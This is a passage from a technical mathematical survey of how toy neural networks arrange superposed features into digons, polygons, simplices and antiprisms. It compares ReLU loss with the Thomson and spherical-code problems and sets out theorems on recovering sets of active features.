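| 180° | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0° | 1 | infinite | 1 |

Squared overlap is lowest at a right angle, so it penalizes a digon as heavily as two identical vectors. Coulomb energy keeps falling until the vectors are opposite. The ReLU energy is zero between 90 and 180 degrees, so it does not distinguish a digon from a perpendicular pair. Elhage and colleagues describe their model as solving a generalized Thomson problem, and this range of zero energy is the main difference from the original Thomson problem.

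Some arrangements are optimal for a wide range of energies. *Packing, coding, and ground states* (2016) gives the example of four points on an ordinary sphere, which form a regular tetrahedron for every inverse power law. *Universally optimal distribution of points on spheres* (Cohn and Kumar, 2006) defines this property precisely. It considers energies that are completely monotonic functions of squared distance, meaning that they are non-negative and decreasing, with successive derivatives that alternate in sign. As a function of the inner product $u$, such an energy is absolutely monotonic, so none of its derivatives is negative. An arrangement is universally optimal if it minimizes every energy of this kind among all arrangements of the same number of points.

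Cohn and Kumar proved universal optimality for the regular polygons, the simplices, the icosahedron and the cross polytopes, which consist of $m$ digons on perpendicular axes. These include most of the shapes in the toy model, but the theorem covers only absolutely monotonic energies, and the ReLU energy is not one. The second derivative of $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)^2$ jumps from 0 to 2 at $u = 0$. Smoothing this jump would not help, because an absolutely monotonic energy is a sum of powers $(1+u)^k$ with non-negative coefficients. If such a sum is zero at $u = 0$, every coefficient is zero, so the energy cannot be zero for obtuse angles and positive for acute ones.

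Some special cases still hold. Cohn and Kumar's proof for the simplex needs only an energy that is convex and decreases with squared distance, and the ReLU energy meets both conditions. For five unit vectors in a plane, a direct argument shows that the regular pentagon has the lowest ReLU energy, $10\cos^2 72° \approx 0.955$. Any gap of 45 degrees or less between neighbouring vectors contributes at least 1 by itself, which exceeds the pentagon's total. If all five gaps are larger than 45 degrees, the energy is a convex function of each gap, so equal gaps give the minimum.

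For five points in space, the best arrangement depends on the choice of energy. Every optimal spherical code consists of two opposite points and three more on the perpendicular plane. Cohn and Kumar show that no arrangement is universally optimal, because some steeper energies are lower for a pyramid with a single point in one hemisphere and a square of four in the other. The ReLU energy is zero for the optimal codes but positive for this pyramid, because neighbouring points of the square are less than 90° apart. According to *Experimental study of energy-minimizing point configurations on spheres*, optimal spherical codes are rarely universally optimal.

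### How many vectors can avoid positive overlaps

In $m$ dimensions, at most $2m$ nonzero vectors can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative. *Hyperorthogonal family of vectors and the associated Gram matrix* (Fuglede, 2014) shows that such a family splits in exactly one way into mutually perpendicular groups that cannot be split further. *On Theorems of Šiňajová, Rankin and Kuperberg Concerning Spherical Point Configurations* (Alfakih, 2019) gives short matrix proofs that also determine the dimensions of the groups.

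Normalizing the $n$ vectors does not change the sign of any inner product, so we can assume they have unit length and write their Gram matrix as $G = I - \Delta$. The matrix $\Delta$ has zeros on its diagonal and $-w_i \cdot w_j$ elsewhere, so none of its entries is negative. Since $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, no eigenvalue of $\Delta$ exceeds 1. The rank of $G$ is at most $m$, so at least $n - m$ of its eigenvalues are zero, and the corresponding eigenvalues of $\Delta$ equal 1.

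We link two vectors if their inner product is negative, and put vectors in the same group if a chain of links connects them. Different groups are perpendicular, so $\Delta$ splits into one block per group. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a classical result on matrices without negative entries, the largest eigenvalue of each connected block occurs only once, so each block has the eigenvalue 1 at most once. A group whose block has this eigenvalue contains one more vector than the dimension of its span. It must contain at least two vectors, because the block of a single vector is just a zero. There are at least $n-m$ such groups, so $2(n-m) \le n$, which gives $n \le 2m$.

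If $m + k$ vectors span the space, exactly $k$ groups have one vector more than their dimension. The Perron–Frobenius theorem also shows that the vectors in each of these groups add up to zero when multiplied by suitable positive weights, so they are the corners of a possibly irregular simplex with the origin inside it. The vectors in any remaining group are linearly independent. For five vectors in three dimensions, $k = 2$, and the groups can be a triangle and a perpendicular digon. They can also be two perpendicular digons and a single vector at right angles to both, which is an example Alfakih uses.

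This result accounts for many of the tegum products in the toy model. Elhage and colleagues noticed that features which might have formed a triangular bipyramid clustered at $D = \frac23$ and $\frac12$, the values for a separate triangle and digon, rather than at $\frac35$, the average for the bipyramid's five corners. When the one-active loss is zero, the features provably split into perpendicular groups, so nothing further about training is needed to explain the split.

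The matrix $\Delta$ also explains why $D = \frac12$ is special. The squared entries in row $i$ of $\Delta$ add up to the $i$-th diagonal entry of $\Delta^2$, which is at most 1 because no eigenvalue of $\Delta$ exceeds 1 in absolute value. The denominator of $D_i$ is then at most 2, so every unit feature vector without positive overlaps has $D_i \ge \frac12$. Regular simplices have the values $\frac12, \frac23, \frac34$ and so on. With equal-length vectors, a value below $\frac12$, such as the pentagon's $\frac25$, implies some positive interference.

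At the limit of $2m$ vectors, every group is a digon. Fuglede describes this case as an orthonormal basis together with its negative. A network that fills every dimension with a digon therefore has no one-active error among its stored features, but any further feature must overlap positively with some other feature.

### Zero energy and spherical codes

For part of this range, from $m+2$ to $2m$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the arrangements with zero ReLU energy are exactly the optimal spherical codes, which solve the Tammes problem. This follows from a bound due to Rankin, which *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) restates. For $m+2$ or more unit vectors, the largest inner product between two of them is at least zero, and it can equal zero only if there are at most $2m$ vectors.

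The Thomson problem allows fewer minimum-energy arrangements. Musin considers $m+k$ points, with $k$ from 2 to $m$, where the angle between any two points is at least 90 degrees. If the energy is a decreasing and strictly convex function of squared distance, as Coulomb energy is, the arrangement of this kind with the lowest energy consists of $k$ perpendicular regular simplices. *Log-optimal (d+2)-configurations in d-dimensions* (2019) gives an equivalent statement for energies written in terms of the inner product. The ReLU energy is not strictly convex, so the simplices that minimize it need not be regular.

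Six vectors in space show how far this differs from line packing. The octahedron has zero ReLU energy, since all its inner products are 0 or $-1$. For the icosahedron's six diagonals, with their overlaps of $\pm1/\sqrt5$, each positive pair costs $2/5$. The squared length of the sum of the six vectors is

$$6 + \frac{2(P - N)}{\sqrt5},$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the numbers of positive and negative pairs. This cannot be negative, and $P + N = 15$, so at least five pairs must be positive. We can reach five by choosing one corner of the icosahedron and the five corners on the ring farthest from it. The lowest possible energy is therefore 2.0, which is as bad as dropping two features altogether.

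### Inputs with two active features

Three unit vectors in a plane have zero ReLU energy whenever all three angles between them are at least 90 degrees. Angles of 100, 120 and 140 degrees therefore give the same one-active loss as three angles of 120 degrees, so the choice between these arrangements depends on $L_2$.

Suppose two features have inner product $-u$ and are active with values $x$ and $y$. The first readout is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - uy)$, so its error is the smaller of $x$ and $uy$. The same holds for the second with $x$ and $y$ exchanged, and the third readout stays at zero. Averaging over values uniform on $[0,1]$ gives an expected squared error for the pair of

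$$\tfrac23 u^2 - \tfrac13 u^3.$$

The equilateral triangle has three pairs with $u = \frac12$, for a total of $\frac38$. A digon with a perpendicular third vector has one pair with $u = 1$ and no other interference, for a total of $\frac13$. For sparse features, the digon arrangement therefore has about 11% lower loss. The equilateral triangle is still a local minimum, but small changes to its angles raise the total only slightly.

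The order reverses if an active feature always has the value 1. The error for a pair is then $2u^2$, which gives 1.5 for the triangle and 2 for the digon with a perpendicular vector. $L_2$ is then the total squared overlap, which the equilateral triangle minimizes because it is a tight frame. When values vary, the ReLU limits the error from a digon, because a readout that should be $x$ can be too low by at most $x$. The two-active term does not support the triangle under the uniform distribution used by Elhage and colleagues, who thought it unsurprising that an equilateral triangle would be optimal for three equally important and equally sparse features.

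Larger groups depend on the distribution of values in the same way. For six features in four dimensions, the error from pairs is:

| Six features in four dimensions | Values uniform on $[0,1]$ | Values always 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two digons and two single vectors | 0.667 | 4 |
| Tetrahedron and digon | 0.704 | 3.33 |
| Two triangles | 0.750 | 3 |

All three arrangements are optimal spherical codes with no one-active error, yet their ranking reverses between the two distributions. Alcala and colleagues found a similar selection among codes in classifiers, whose class vectors often settle into a regular simplex late in training, an effect known as neural collapse. When there are too many classes for a simplex, which optimal spherical code has the lowest cross-entropy loss depends on a temperature parameter that controls how sharply the classifier separates the classes. For six vectors, a low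 temperature favors the tetrahedron with a digon and a high temperature favors two triangles.

Triangles are harder to explain when there are more features than the network can store. Four features in a plane can form two digons, or three of them can form a triangle while the network drops the fourth. At $p = 0.05$, the expected error is 0.0017 for the two digons and 0.017 for the triangle. With unit lengths, zero bias for stored features and the best constant output for dropped ones, triangles are never the best use of a dimension. Digons have lower loss than triangles until $p$ reaches about 0.74, and giving each stored feature its own dimension has lower loss than digons once $p$ exceeds about 0.57. Different lengths and biases could change this for dense features. Unless they do, the triangles in networks with 400 features must reflect how training proceeds more than which arrangement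 has the lowest loss.

### Six features in a plane

For sparse features in larger groups, the bias can change which shape is best. With six features in a plane, the network can form a square and drop two features, form a pentagon and drop one, or store all six in a hexagon. With unit lengths and zero bias, the loss is 2.00 for the square and $0.955 + 1$, or 1.95, for the pentagon. The hexagon has six neighbouring pairs at 60 degrees, and each adds $2 \times \frac14$, for a total of 3.00. The pentagon is slightly better than the square, and the hexagon is much worse.

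Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out the one-active loss for any lengths and biases. For a regular polygon with 5, 6 or 7 corners, only the two nearest neighbours of a vector have a positive overlap with it. Let every vector have squared length $a$ and bias $b \le 0$, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between neighbours. As long as $b \ge -ac$, the cost per stored feature on the scale used here is

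$$\frac{2(ac+b)^3}{ac} + (1-a)^2 - 3(1-a)b + 3b^2 + \frac{b^3}{a^2} + \frac{b^3}{a}.$$

The first term is the interference that remains in the two neighbours after the bias has removed part of it. The other terms are the error in the feature's own readout. Minimizing over $a$ and $b$ gives the last two columns of this table:

| Shape | Dropped features | Cost at unit length, zero bias | Best length and bias | Cost at best length and bias |
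|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 2.00 | 1, 0 | 2.00 |
| Pentagon | 1 | 1.95 | 1.170, −0.282 | 1.24 |
| Hexagon | 0 | 3.00 | 1.321, −0.618 | 0.87 |

The order of the pentagon and hexagon reverses. The pentagon's own loss falls from 0.955 to 0.237, while the hexagon's falls from 3.00 to 0.867. These values agree with those of Chen and colleagues, who report losses of 0.0687 for the pentagon and 0.0482 for the hexagon. They average the loss over inputs with one active feature and so divide by $3n = 18$.

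The bias lowers the total error but makes the network less accurate on small feature values. In the hexagon, the readout of an active feature is $1.744t - 0.618$, which the ReLU sets to zero when $t$ is below 0.35. A feature with value 0.3 therefore gives the same output as an absent one. In the pentagon, the readout is zero only when $t$ is below 0.21.

With more features available, the best regular polygon is the heptagon. Chen and colleagues' formulas give total losses of 0.237, 0.867, 1.749 and 2.773 for polygons with five, six, seven and eight corners. Adding a sixth corner raises the loss by 0.63 and a seventh by 0.88, both less than dropping a feature would. Adding an eighth raises it by 1.02, slightly more than dropping that feature would.

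Chen and colleagues proved that the polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the one-active loss, meaning that the loss does not change to first order near them. They also searched numerically for regular polygons with 9 to 203 corners, excluding multiples of four, that had a suitable length and negative bias, and found none. A critical point need not be the lowest minimum, so these results do not rule out an irregular arrangement with a lower loss.

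### Eight features in space

Elhage and colleagues found features with dimensionality near $\frac38$, which they identified with the square antiprism. They noted that the antiprism solves the Thomson problem for eight charges. More generally, they linked the shapes they found to uniform polytopes, whose corners are all alike. For the antiprism, being a uniform polyhedron, a Thomson solution and a tight frame are three different conditions.

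The antiprism's two squares lie at heights $h$ and $-h$, and each corner is at distance $r$ from the vertical axis, where $r^2 = 1 - h^2$. A corner's inner product is $h^2$ with each of its two neighbours on the same square and $r^2/\sqrt2 - h^2$ with each of the two nearest corners on the other square.

A uniform polyhedron has regular faces, so all its edges are equal and these two inner products must agree. This gives $h^2 = 1/(1+2\sqrt2) \approx 0.261$. The four nearest corners then have inner product 0.261, the opposite corner of the same square has $-0.478$, and the remaining two have $-0.784$. The denominator of $D$ is therefore

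$$1 + 4(0.261)^2 + (0.478)^2 + 2(0.784)^2 \approx 2.73,$$

which gives $D \approx 0.366$.

The frame operator is $8h^2$ along the axis and $4r^2$ in each perpendicular direction, so the antiprism is a tight frame when $h^2 = \frac13$, as in the cube, and $D$ is then $\frac38$. Minimizing the Coulomb energy gives a height between the two, and so does minimizing the ReLU energy:

| Condition on the antiprism | $h^2$ | $D$ | ReLU energy |
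|---|---|---|---|
| All edges equal | 0.261 | 0.366 | 2.18 |
| Lowest ReLU energy | 0.308 | 0.374 | 2.04 |
| Lowest Coulomb energy | 0.314 | 0.374 | 2.05 |
| Tight frame | 0.333 | 0.375 | 2.08 |

A measured dimensionality near 0.37 is not enough to reliably distinguish these cases from one another or from the cube, which has a ReLU energy of 2.67. The energies do, however, explain why a network would be more likely to learn an antiprism than a cube.

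At unit length and zero bias, even the best antiprism has a slightly higher loss than an octahedron with two features dropped, whose loss is 2.00. But with the best common length and bias, the equal-edged antiprism has a loss of only about 0.31. As with the hexagon, the simplified energy overstates the loss of a shape with many small positive overlaps, because a bias can remove small overlaps with little added loss.

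### Why the groups stay small

The same calculation favors much larger groups when only one feature is ever active. Suppose all stored vectors have squared length $a$ and the cosine of the angle between any two of them is at most $c$. A bias of $-ac$ then removes all interference from a single active feature, whose own readout becomes $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - c)$. Choosing the best $a$ leaves a cost of

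$$\frac{3c^2 + c^3}{4}$$

per stored feature. This increases with $c$, so when the bias has to remove all the interference, the best arrangement of a given number of features is an optimal spherical code.

The resulting loss can be very low. Cohn and Kumar's list of universally optimal arrangements includes 552 unit vectors in 23 dimensions, with inner products $-1$ and $\pm\frac15$, which point in both directions along 276 equiangular lines. A network with 30 hidden dimensions could assign 400 of these vectors to its 400 features. With $c = \frac15$, each feature adds 0.032 to the loss, for a total of 12.8. Thirty digons store only 60 features and drop the other 340, for a loss of 340.

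This advantage disappears when many features are active together. With 20 active features and overlaps of size $\frac15$, the interference in a readout is typically about 0.5 even at unit length, while feature values only range from 0 to 1. A feature in a digon receives interference only when its partner is active, which happens on one input in 20 at $p = 0.05$. Elhage and colleagues suggested that networks separate features into perpendicular groups to avoid interference from many features at once. Digons and pentagons therefore have low energy when inputs activate many features in the whole network but rarely more than one in the same group.

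## Theorems on decoding: how many active features each arrangement can recover

When several features in the same group are active, their readouts interfere, but the output may still correctly identify the active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues measure success by this criterion, called support recovery because the support of an input is its set of active features. They keep the toy model's readout, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx+b)$, but restrict every feature to 0 or 1 and require only that the output be positive for active features and zero for the rest. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) explain in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that with more features than dimensions, no linear readout can return every value exactly, but a readout with a threshold can recover the support exactly.

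The triangle recovers the support of $(1,1,0)$, but it can fail when values are not restricted to 0 and 1. For the input $(1, 0.4, 0)$, the first two readouts before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.1, so the ReLU removes the second feature. When values are drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, as in the toy model, the triangle loses one feature on half of the inputs with exactly two active.

### An exact criterion

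Suppose at most $k$ features are active, and consider the readout of feature $i$ before the bias. If feature $i$ is inactive, the readout is highest when the active features are those with the largest positive inner products with $w_i$. Call the sum of the $k$ largest $P_k(i)$. If feature $i$ is active, up to $k-1$ others can be active too, and the readout can fall to $|w_i|^2 - N_{k-1}(i)$, where $N_{k-1}(i)$ adds up the sizes of the $k-1$ most negative inner products. (If a row has too few inner products of one sign, the sum includes only those it has.) The bias shifts both values equally, so a suitable bias exists exactly when

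$$P_k(i) + N_{k-1}(i) < |w_i|^2.$$

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the network recovers every support of up to $k$ features if and only if this inequality holds for every $i$, in which case the bias $b_i = -P_k(i)$ works. They write $k(W)$ for the largest such $k$. It can be computed just by sorting the rows of the Gram matrix, whereas the corresponding condition in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, is hard to check for a given matrix.

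For unit vectors, the left-hand side must be below 1. The table gives its largest value over all features at $k=2$, and the number of two-feature inputs that the best biases can recover while still handling every single active feature:

| Arrangement | Left-hand side at $k=2$ | $k(W)$ | Two-feature inputs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.50 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Tetrahedron | 0.33 | 3 | 6 of 6 |
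| Octahedron | 1.00 | 1 | 12 of 15 |
| Pentagon | 1.43 | 1 | 5 of 10 |
| Six icosahedron diagonals | 1.34 | 1 | 10 of 15 |

In the last row, the vectors point along the diagonals so that as few pairs as possible have a positive inner product. Decoding fails for the octahedron only when both members of a digon are active. It fails for the pentagon when two non-neighbouring corners are active, because each then has a readout of 0.191, while the inactive corner between them has a readout of 0.618.

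$k(W)$ is a coarse score for arrangements. Any set of distinct unit vectors passes the test at $k=1$, so a polygon with a thousand corners scores the same as a pentagon. A single digon anywhere in the network limits $k(W)$ to 1, however well the other features decode.

### Equiangular tight frames and Gaussian vectors

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also define a simpler number, $k'(W)$, which ignores the signs of the inner products. It is the largest $k$ such that, for every feature $i$, the $k-1$ largest absolute values of its inner products with other features add up to less than $|w_i|^2$. They show that $\lfloor k'(W)/2 \rfloor \le k(W) \le k'(W)$. If no two features have a positive inner product, $k(W) = k'(W)$, so a simplex in $m$ dimensions recovers any $m$ of its $m+1$ features.

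ETFs with more than $m+1$ vectors are at the lower limit. If their coherence is $\mu$, then

$$k'(W) = \left\lceil \frac1\mu \right\rceil, \qquad k(W) = \left\lfloor \frac{k'(W)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

At least one vector has enough inner products of both signs for the worst case to use $k$ positive and $k-1$ negative ones, so the criterion becomes $(2k-1)\mu < 1$. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove this using the link between real ETFs and strongly regular graphs. Flipping the signs of vectors until one row of the Gram matrix is entirely positive fixes the number of negative entries in every other row. If two rows both had nearly all their entries of one sign, that number would be wrong, so at most one row can be that unbalanced.

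An ETF of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions has coherence $\frac17$, which gives $k(W) = 3$. With four active features, an inactive feature's readout can reach $\frac47$ and an active feature's can fall to $1 - \frac37 = \frac47$, so no threshold separates them. The 276 equiangular lines in 23 dimensions have coherence $\frac15$ and allow two active features. The 552 vectors that point both ways along those lines gave a very low loss with one active feature, but any 400 of them include opposite pairs and therefore allow only one active feature.

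When $n$ is much larger than $m$, the Welch value is close to $1/\sqrt m$ and an ETF can guarantee only about $\sqrt m/2$ active features. Random directions do almost as well. For a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with $n \ge m \ge 100$, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 90%,

$$\left\lfloor \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{m}{\log(40n^2)}} \right\rfloor \le k'(W) \le \left\lceil \tfrac32\sqrt{5m} \right\rceil.$$

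The lower bound grows as $\sqrt m$, like the ETF formula, but is smaller by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. For 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, the lower bound is 9, whereas the ETF formula would give 106.

### Random inputs

These guarantees cover every set of active features, including very unlikely ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that the 50-vector ETF recovers an input with six active features, although its guarantee covers at most three. Digons exceed their guarantee by more. Thirty digons storing 60 features have $k(W) = 1$, but they fail only when both members of some pair are active. At $p = 0.05$, three features are active on average, and the digons recover the full support on 93% of inputs.

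For a general result, Ivanitskiy and colleagues make each feature active independently with probability $p$ and choose the bias

$$b_i = -\tfrac12|w_i|^2 - p\sum_{j\ne i} w_i\cdot w_j.$$

For unit vectors, the value entering the ReLU is then

$$\left(x_i - \tfrac12\right) + \sum_{j \neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)(x_j - p).$$

The first term is $\frac12$ for an active feature and $-\frac12$ for an inactive one. The sum is the interference with its average removed, and the readout is correct whenever the sum's absolute value is below $\frac12$. In a tight frame of unit vectors, the variance of the sum is $p(1-p)(n/m - 1)$. This is less than $k/m$, where $k = pn$ is now the expected number of active features.

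The typical interference is therefore at most about $\sqrt{k/m}$. In the worst case, $k$ overlaps of size about $1/\sqrt m$ all have the same sign and add up to $k/\sqrt m$. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) describes this case as an adversary that picks features whose vectors align with one readout. $k$ can grow like $\sqrt m$ if the worst-case interference must stay below a constant, and almost like $m$ if only the typical interference must stay small. The gap from $m$ is a logarithmic factor, which comes from requiring all $n$ readouts to be correct on the same input.

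The theorem guarantees full support recovery with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ for a tight frame of unit vectors if

$$p \le \frac mn\left(\frac{1}{8\log(2n/\varepsilon)} - \frac{\mu}{6}\right).$$

When coherence is well below $1/\log n$, the theorem allows $k$ of order $m/\log n$. It does not cover digons, which have coherence 1, even though they often decode correctly. Its condition is also strict at ordinary sizes. For 400 unit vectors in 30 dimensions, the Welch bound makes the right-hand side negative for every failure probability, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a toy model of that size that stores all its features. With 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, coherence equal to the Welch value and a 1% failure probability, the theorem allows about 58 active features on average, only slightly more than the 53 that the worst-case formula would allow for an ETF.

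Li and colleagues find a sharper answer for Gaussian vectors and a random set of exactly $k$ active features. Readouts of active features scatter around 1 and those of inactive features around 0, both with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/m}$. The lowest of the $k$ active readouts is about $\sqrt{2\log k}$ standard deviations below 1, and the highest of the $n-k$ inactive ones is about $\sqrt{2\log(n-k)}$ above 0. A single threshold fits between them when

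$$m > k\left(\sqrt{2\log k} + \sqrt{2\log(n-k)}\right)^2.$$

As $k$ and $n/k$ grow, recovery succeeds almost surely above this width and fails almost surely below it. The best threshold is slightly above one half because inactive features outnumber active ones and so have larger extremes.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) allows active features to take any values between −1 and 1. For one fixed support and random unit vectors, a width of $\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$ keeps every readout within $\varepsilon$ of its feature's value with probability at least $1-\delta$, if there is no other noise. In simulations with up to 24 active features, 4,096 features in total and 512 dimensions, a Gaussian approximation of the interference predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. The guarantee applies to each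 support separately, so it does not ensure that a single set of vectors works for every support.

### Other decoders

A different arrangement or a separate decoder cannot remove the worst-case limit. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, let the decoder have its own vectors $b_i$ and ask how wide the hidden layer must be for one linear map to recover every input with at most $k$ active features, to within a fixed error $\varepsilon$ per feature. A width of order $k^2\log n$ is enough, because random vectors then have coherence below $\varepsilon/k$ and $k$ overlaps cannot add up to more than $\varepsilon$. For $k$ small compared with $n$, they also prove that the width must be at least of order

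$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac nk.$$

The proof starts from the matrix of inner products $b_i \cdot a_j$ between decoder vectors and feature vectors. Its rank is at most $m$ and its diagonal entries are close to 1. By a theorem of Alon, such a matrix must have a large off-diagonal entry if its rank is too low, so every sufficiently large subset of the features contains two that interfere by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that some readout has at least $2k$ interfering features. At least $k$ of them interfere with the same sign, and activating those together produces an error above $\varepsilon$.

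Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for recovering the support of binary inputs, even with a bias and a ReLU. The ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if its output separates active from inactive features, a threshold on the linear readout also separates them. The ReLU greatly reduces the toy model's squared error, but it does not change how the worst-case number of recoverable features grows with width.

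A separate decoder weakens the case for evenly spread vectors. Garg and colleagues construct feature vectors that all point in nearly the same direction and still allow linear recovery at a width of order $k^2\log n$. They start from nearly orthogonal vectors, add a large multiple of one common vector to every feature vector, and add a multiple of a different common vector to every decoder vector. The two common vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to everything else, so they barely affect the readouts. But if all the vectors must have length close to 1, the feature vectors must be nearly orthogonal.

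Sparse optimization avoids the quadratic growth. One method, $\ell_1$ minimization, finds the input with the smallest sum of absolute values among all inputs that would produce the observed hidden state. With suitable feature vectors, it exactly recovers every input with at most $k$ active features at a width of order $k\log(n/k)$. Random vectors are suitable with high probability. A fixed readout treats interference as noise, but this decoder must fit the whole hidden state at once and can attribute the interference to the features that caused it. Shi and colleagues point out that wide angles between feature vectors are not enough, since the triangle maps $(1,1,1)$ to zero.

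Li and colleagues compare their threshold with known results for $\ell_1$ minimization and for the Lasso, which fits the hidden state by least squares with a penalty on the sum of absolute values. The table applies the leading-order formulas to 100 active features out of a million:

| Decoder and vectors | Inputs covered | Approximate width | Width in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU readout, ETF (if one existed) | Every support | $4k^2$ | 38,000 |
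| Threshold readout, Gaussian vectors | Typical support | $k(\sqrt{2\log k}+\sqrt{2\log(n-k)})^2$ | 6,900 |
| Lasso, Gaussian vectors | Typical support | $2k\log(n-k)$ | 2,800 |
| $\ell_1$ minimization, Gaussian vectors | Typical non-negative input | $2k\log(n/k)$ | 1,800 |

The first width in the example comes from the exact ETF formula. If $\log k$ is negligible compared with $\log n$, the last three formulas all approach $2k\log n$. So for very sparse random inputs, a simple threshold on random directions needs little more width than sparse optimization does.

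### Recoverable arrangements and trained ones

These theorems concern what a decoder can recover from a set of vectors that is either given or chosen for the purpose. They do not show that gradient descent finds such a set, and support recovery can rank arrangements differently from the toy model's loss. For three features in a plane, a decoder can recover any two active features from a triangle, but it can fail with two when the arrangement is a digon and a perpendicular vector. For six features in four dimensions, it can also recover any two from two triangles, but it can fail with either alternative that contains a digon. With the toy model's uniform feature values, however, the arrangements with digons have the lower error in both cases when two features are active.

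Borobia and colleagues tested the effect of the loss by training 400 small networks of varying width, number of features and sparsity. For each network, they calculated how many features can be active before some feature becomes impossible to detect reliably with any linear rule and threshold, under the worst combination of feature values. With squared error, this limit fell to 1 at every width. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it rose with width and reached about 10.5 at 400 dimensions.

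## Experiments with identical, independent features

The experiments where the regular shapes first appeared also used squared error as the loss. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 identical features and 30 hidden dimensions, varying only the sparsity. They report that the exact sizes matter little. Once features far outnumber hidden dimensions, adding more features has almost no effect, while doubling the hidden dimensions doubles the number of features the network stores. Perpendicular groups of features would behave this way, because extra dimensions can hold extra groups without disturbing the existing ones.

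### Plateaus at 1 and one half

In these networks, the vector of a stored feature has squared length close to 1 and the vector of a dropped feature has squared length close to 0. The sum of all the squared lengths, written $\|W\|_F^2$, is therefore roughly the number of stored features, and

$$D^* = \frac{m}{\|W\|_F^2}$$

is the average number of dimensions per stored feature. When Elhage and colleagues plotted $D^*$ against sparsity, the curve flattened at two values, 1 and $\frac12$. On the second plateau the features form digons, so 30 dimensions hold about 60 features. This plateau covers a wide range of sparsity, as the loss calculation would suggest.

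The plateau at 1 can occur without 30 features each having their own dimension. When every feature is always active, the network behaves like the linear model, which does equally well with any $W$ for which $WW^T = I$. Such a matrix has total squared length 30, so $D^* = 1$ even when all 400 features share that total. Elhage and colleagues saw no cluster of features at $D = 1$ and give the same reason, that for dense features the directions of single features are no better than any others.

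Shi and colleagues recount a related calculation by Tom McGrath that shows how much the bias matters. For two features on a line in a network without a bias, both vectors point the same way if the features are dense enough, with $w_1 = w_2 = 1/\sqrt2$. Each readout is the average of the two feature values. When the features are always active, the total squared error is $\frac1{12}$, compared with $\frac13$ for a digon or for a network that drops one feature. A bias removes this advantage, because a network that drops one feature can then output that feature's mean and also reach $\frac1{12}$.

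### Shapes behind the curve

An average can combine features from several different shapes, so Elhage and colleagues also plotted the dimensionality $D_i$ of every feature in every network. The points clustered at six values, which they matched to tetrahedra ($\frac34$), triangles ($\frac23$), digons ($\frac12$), pentagons ($\frac25$), square antiprisms ($\frac38$) and dropped features (0). Random vectors would not produce such clusters. For example, 400 unit vectors pointing in random directions in 30 dimensions would each have a dimensionality of about 0.07.

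Different shapes can have the same dimensionality, so the clusters alone do not show which shapes are present. Elhage and colleagues therefore drew each network as a graph, with links between features that interfere. Features in perpendicular groups are in separate pieces of the graph, which can be inspected one by one.

No cluster appeared at $\frac35$, the value for the triangular bipyramid, which solves the Thomson problem for five charges. Instead, points appeared together at $\frac23$ and $\frac12$, which matches the split into a triangle and a digon that the loss calculation already explained.

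The table compares these observations with the predictions from the earlier sections. For an individual shape, the packing and Thomson columns list the solutions to those problems for the same number of vectors in the space they occupy. The first and last rows concern the whole network.

| Observation | Tight frames at full capacity | Best line packing | Thomson energy | ReLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
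| Digons over a wide range of sparsity | Allowed | Miss | Hit, given 60 stored features | Hit |
| Triangles and tetrahedra | Allowed | Hit | Hit | Partial: no one-active error, but digons store more features |
| Pentagons | Allowed | Hit | Hit | Partial: hexagons and heptagons can have lower loss |
| Square antiprisms | Nearly allowed | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| $\frac23$ and $\frac12$ in place of $\frac35$ | Allowed | Miss | Hit | Hit |
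| Small groups, with other features dropped | Allowed | Miss | Miss | Partial: depends on sparsity |

The first column has no misses mainly because it rules out so little. Line packing does worst, since it treats a digon as a single line. It also fails for the antiprism, because any eight of the ten diagonals of a dodecahedron are farther apart than the antiprism's eight lines. Thomson energy gets every individual shape right but doesn't explain why features are dropped or why the rest divide into groups.

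The ReLU loss explains the most, but not everything. In the sparse limit, hexagons and heptagons in a plane have lower loss than pentagons with extra features dropped. Hexagons would appear at $D = \frac13$ and heptagons at $D = \frac27$, but Elhage and colleagues list no cluster at either value. This could be because some inputs have several active features, or because training stops at a pentagon, as it did in later experiments in two dimensions.

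### Jumps during training

Elhage and colleagues also tracked the training of one network that ended with all its stored features in digons. For most of training, the dimensionality of each feature stayed nearly constant. At a few moments, the dimensionality of some features jumped to a different value, and some features exchanged places. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second.

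Features would exchange places because capacity is limited. Thirty complete digons use all 30 dimensions, so a dropped feature's share can rise to $\frac12$ only if another feature's share falls. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps of this kind. They showed the effect in a single run and described their look at training as a brief detour.

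### Full capacity and random vectors

Ivanov and colleagues measured capacity use on a much larger scale. They fixed the number of features at 1,024 and trained networks at 32 widths between 16 and 512 dimensions and 50 sparsities between 0 and 0.99, with two random seeds for each combination. In these 3,200 runs, the dimensionalities added up to approximately $m$, falling slightly further short when features were very sparse.

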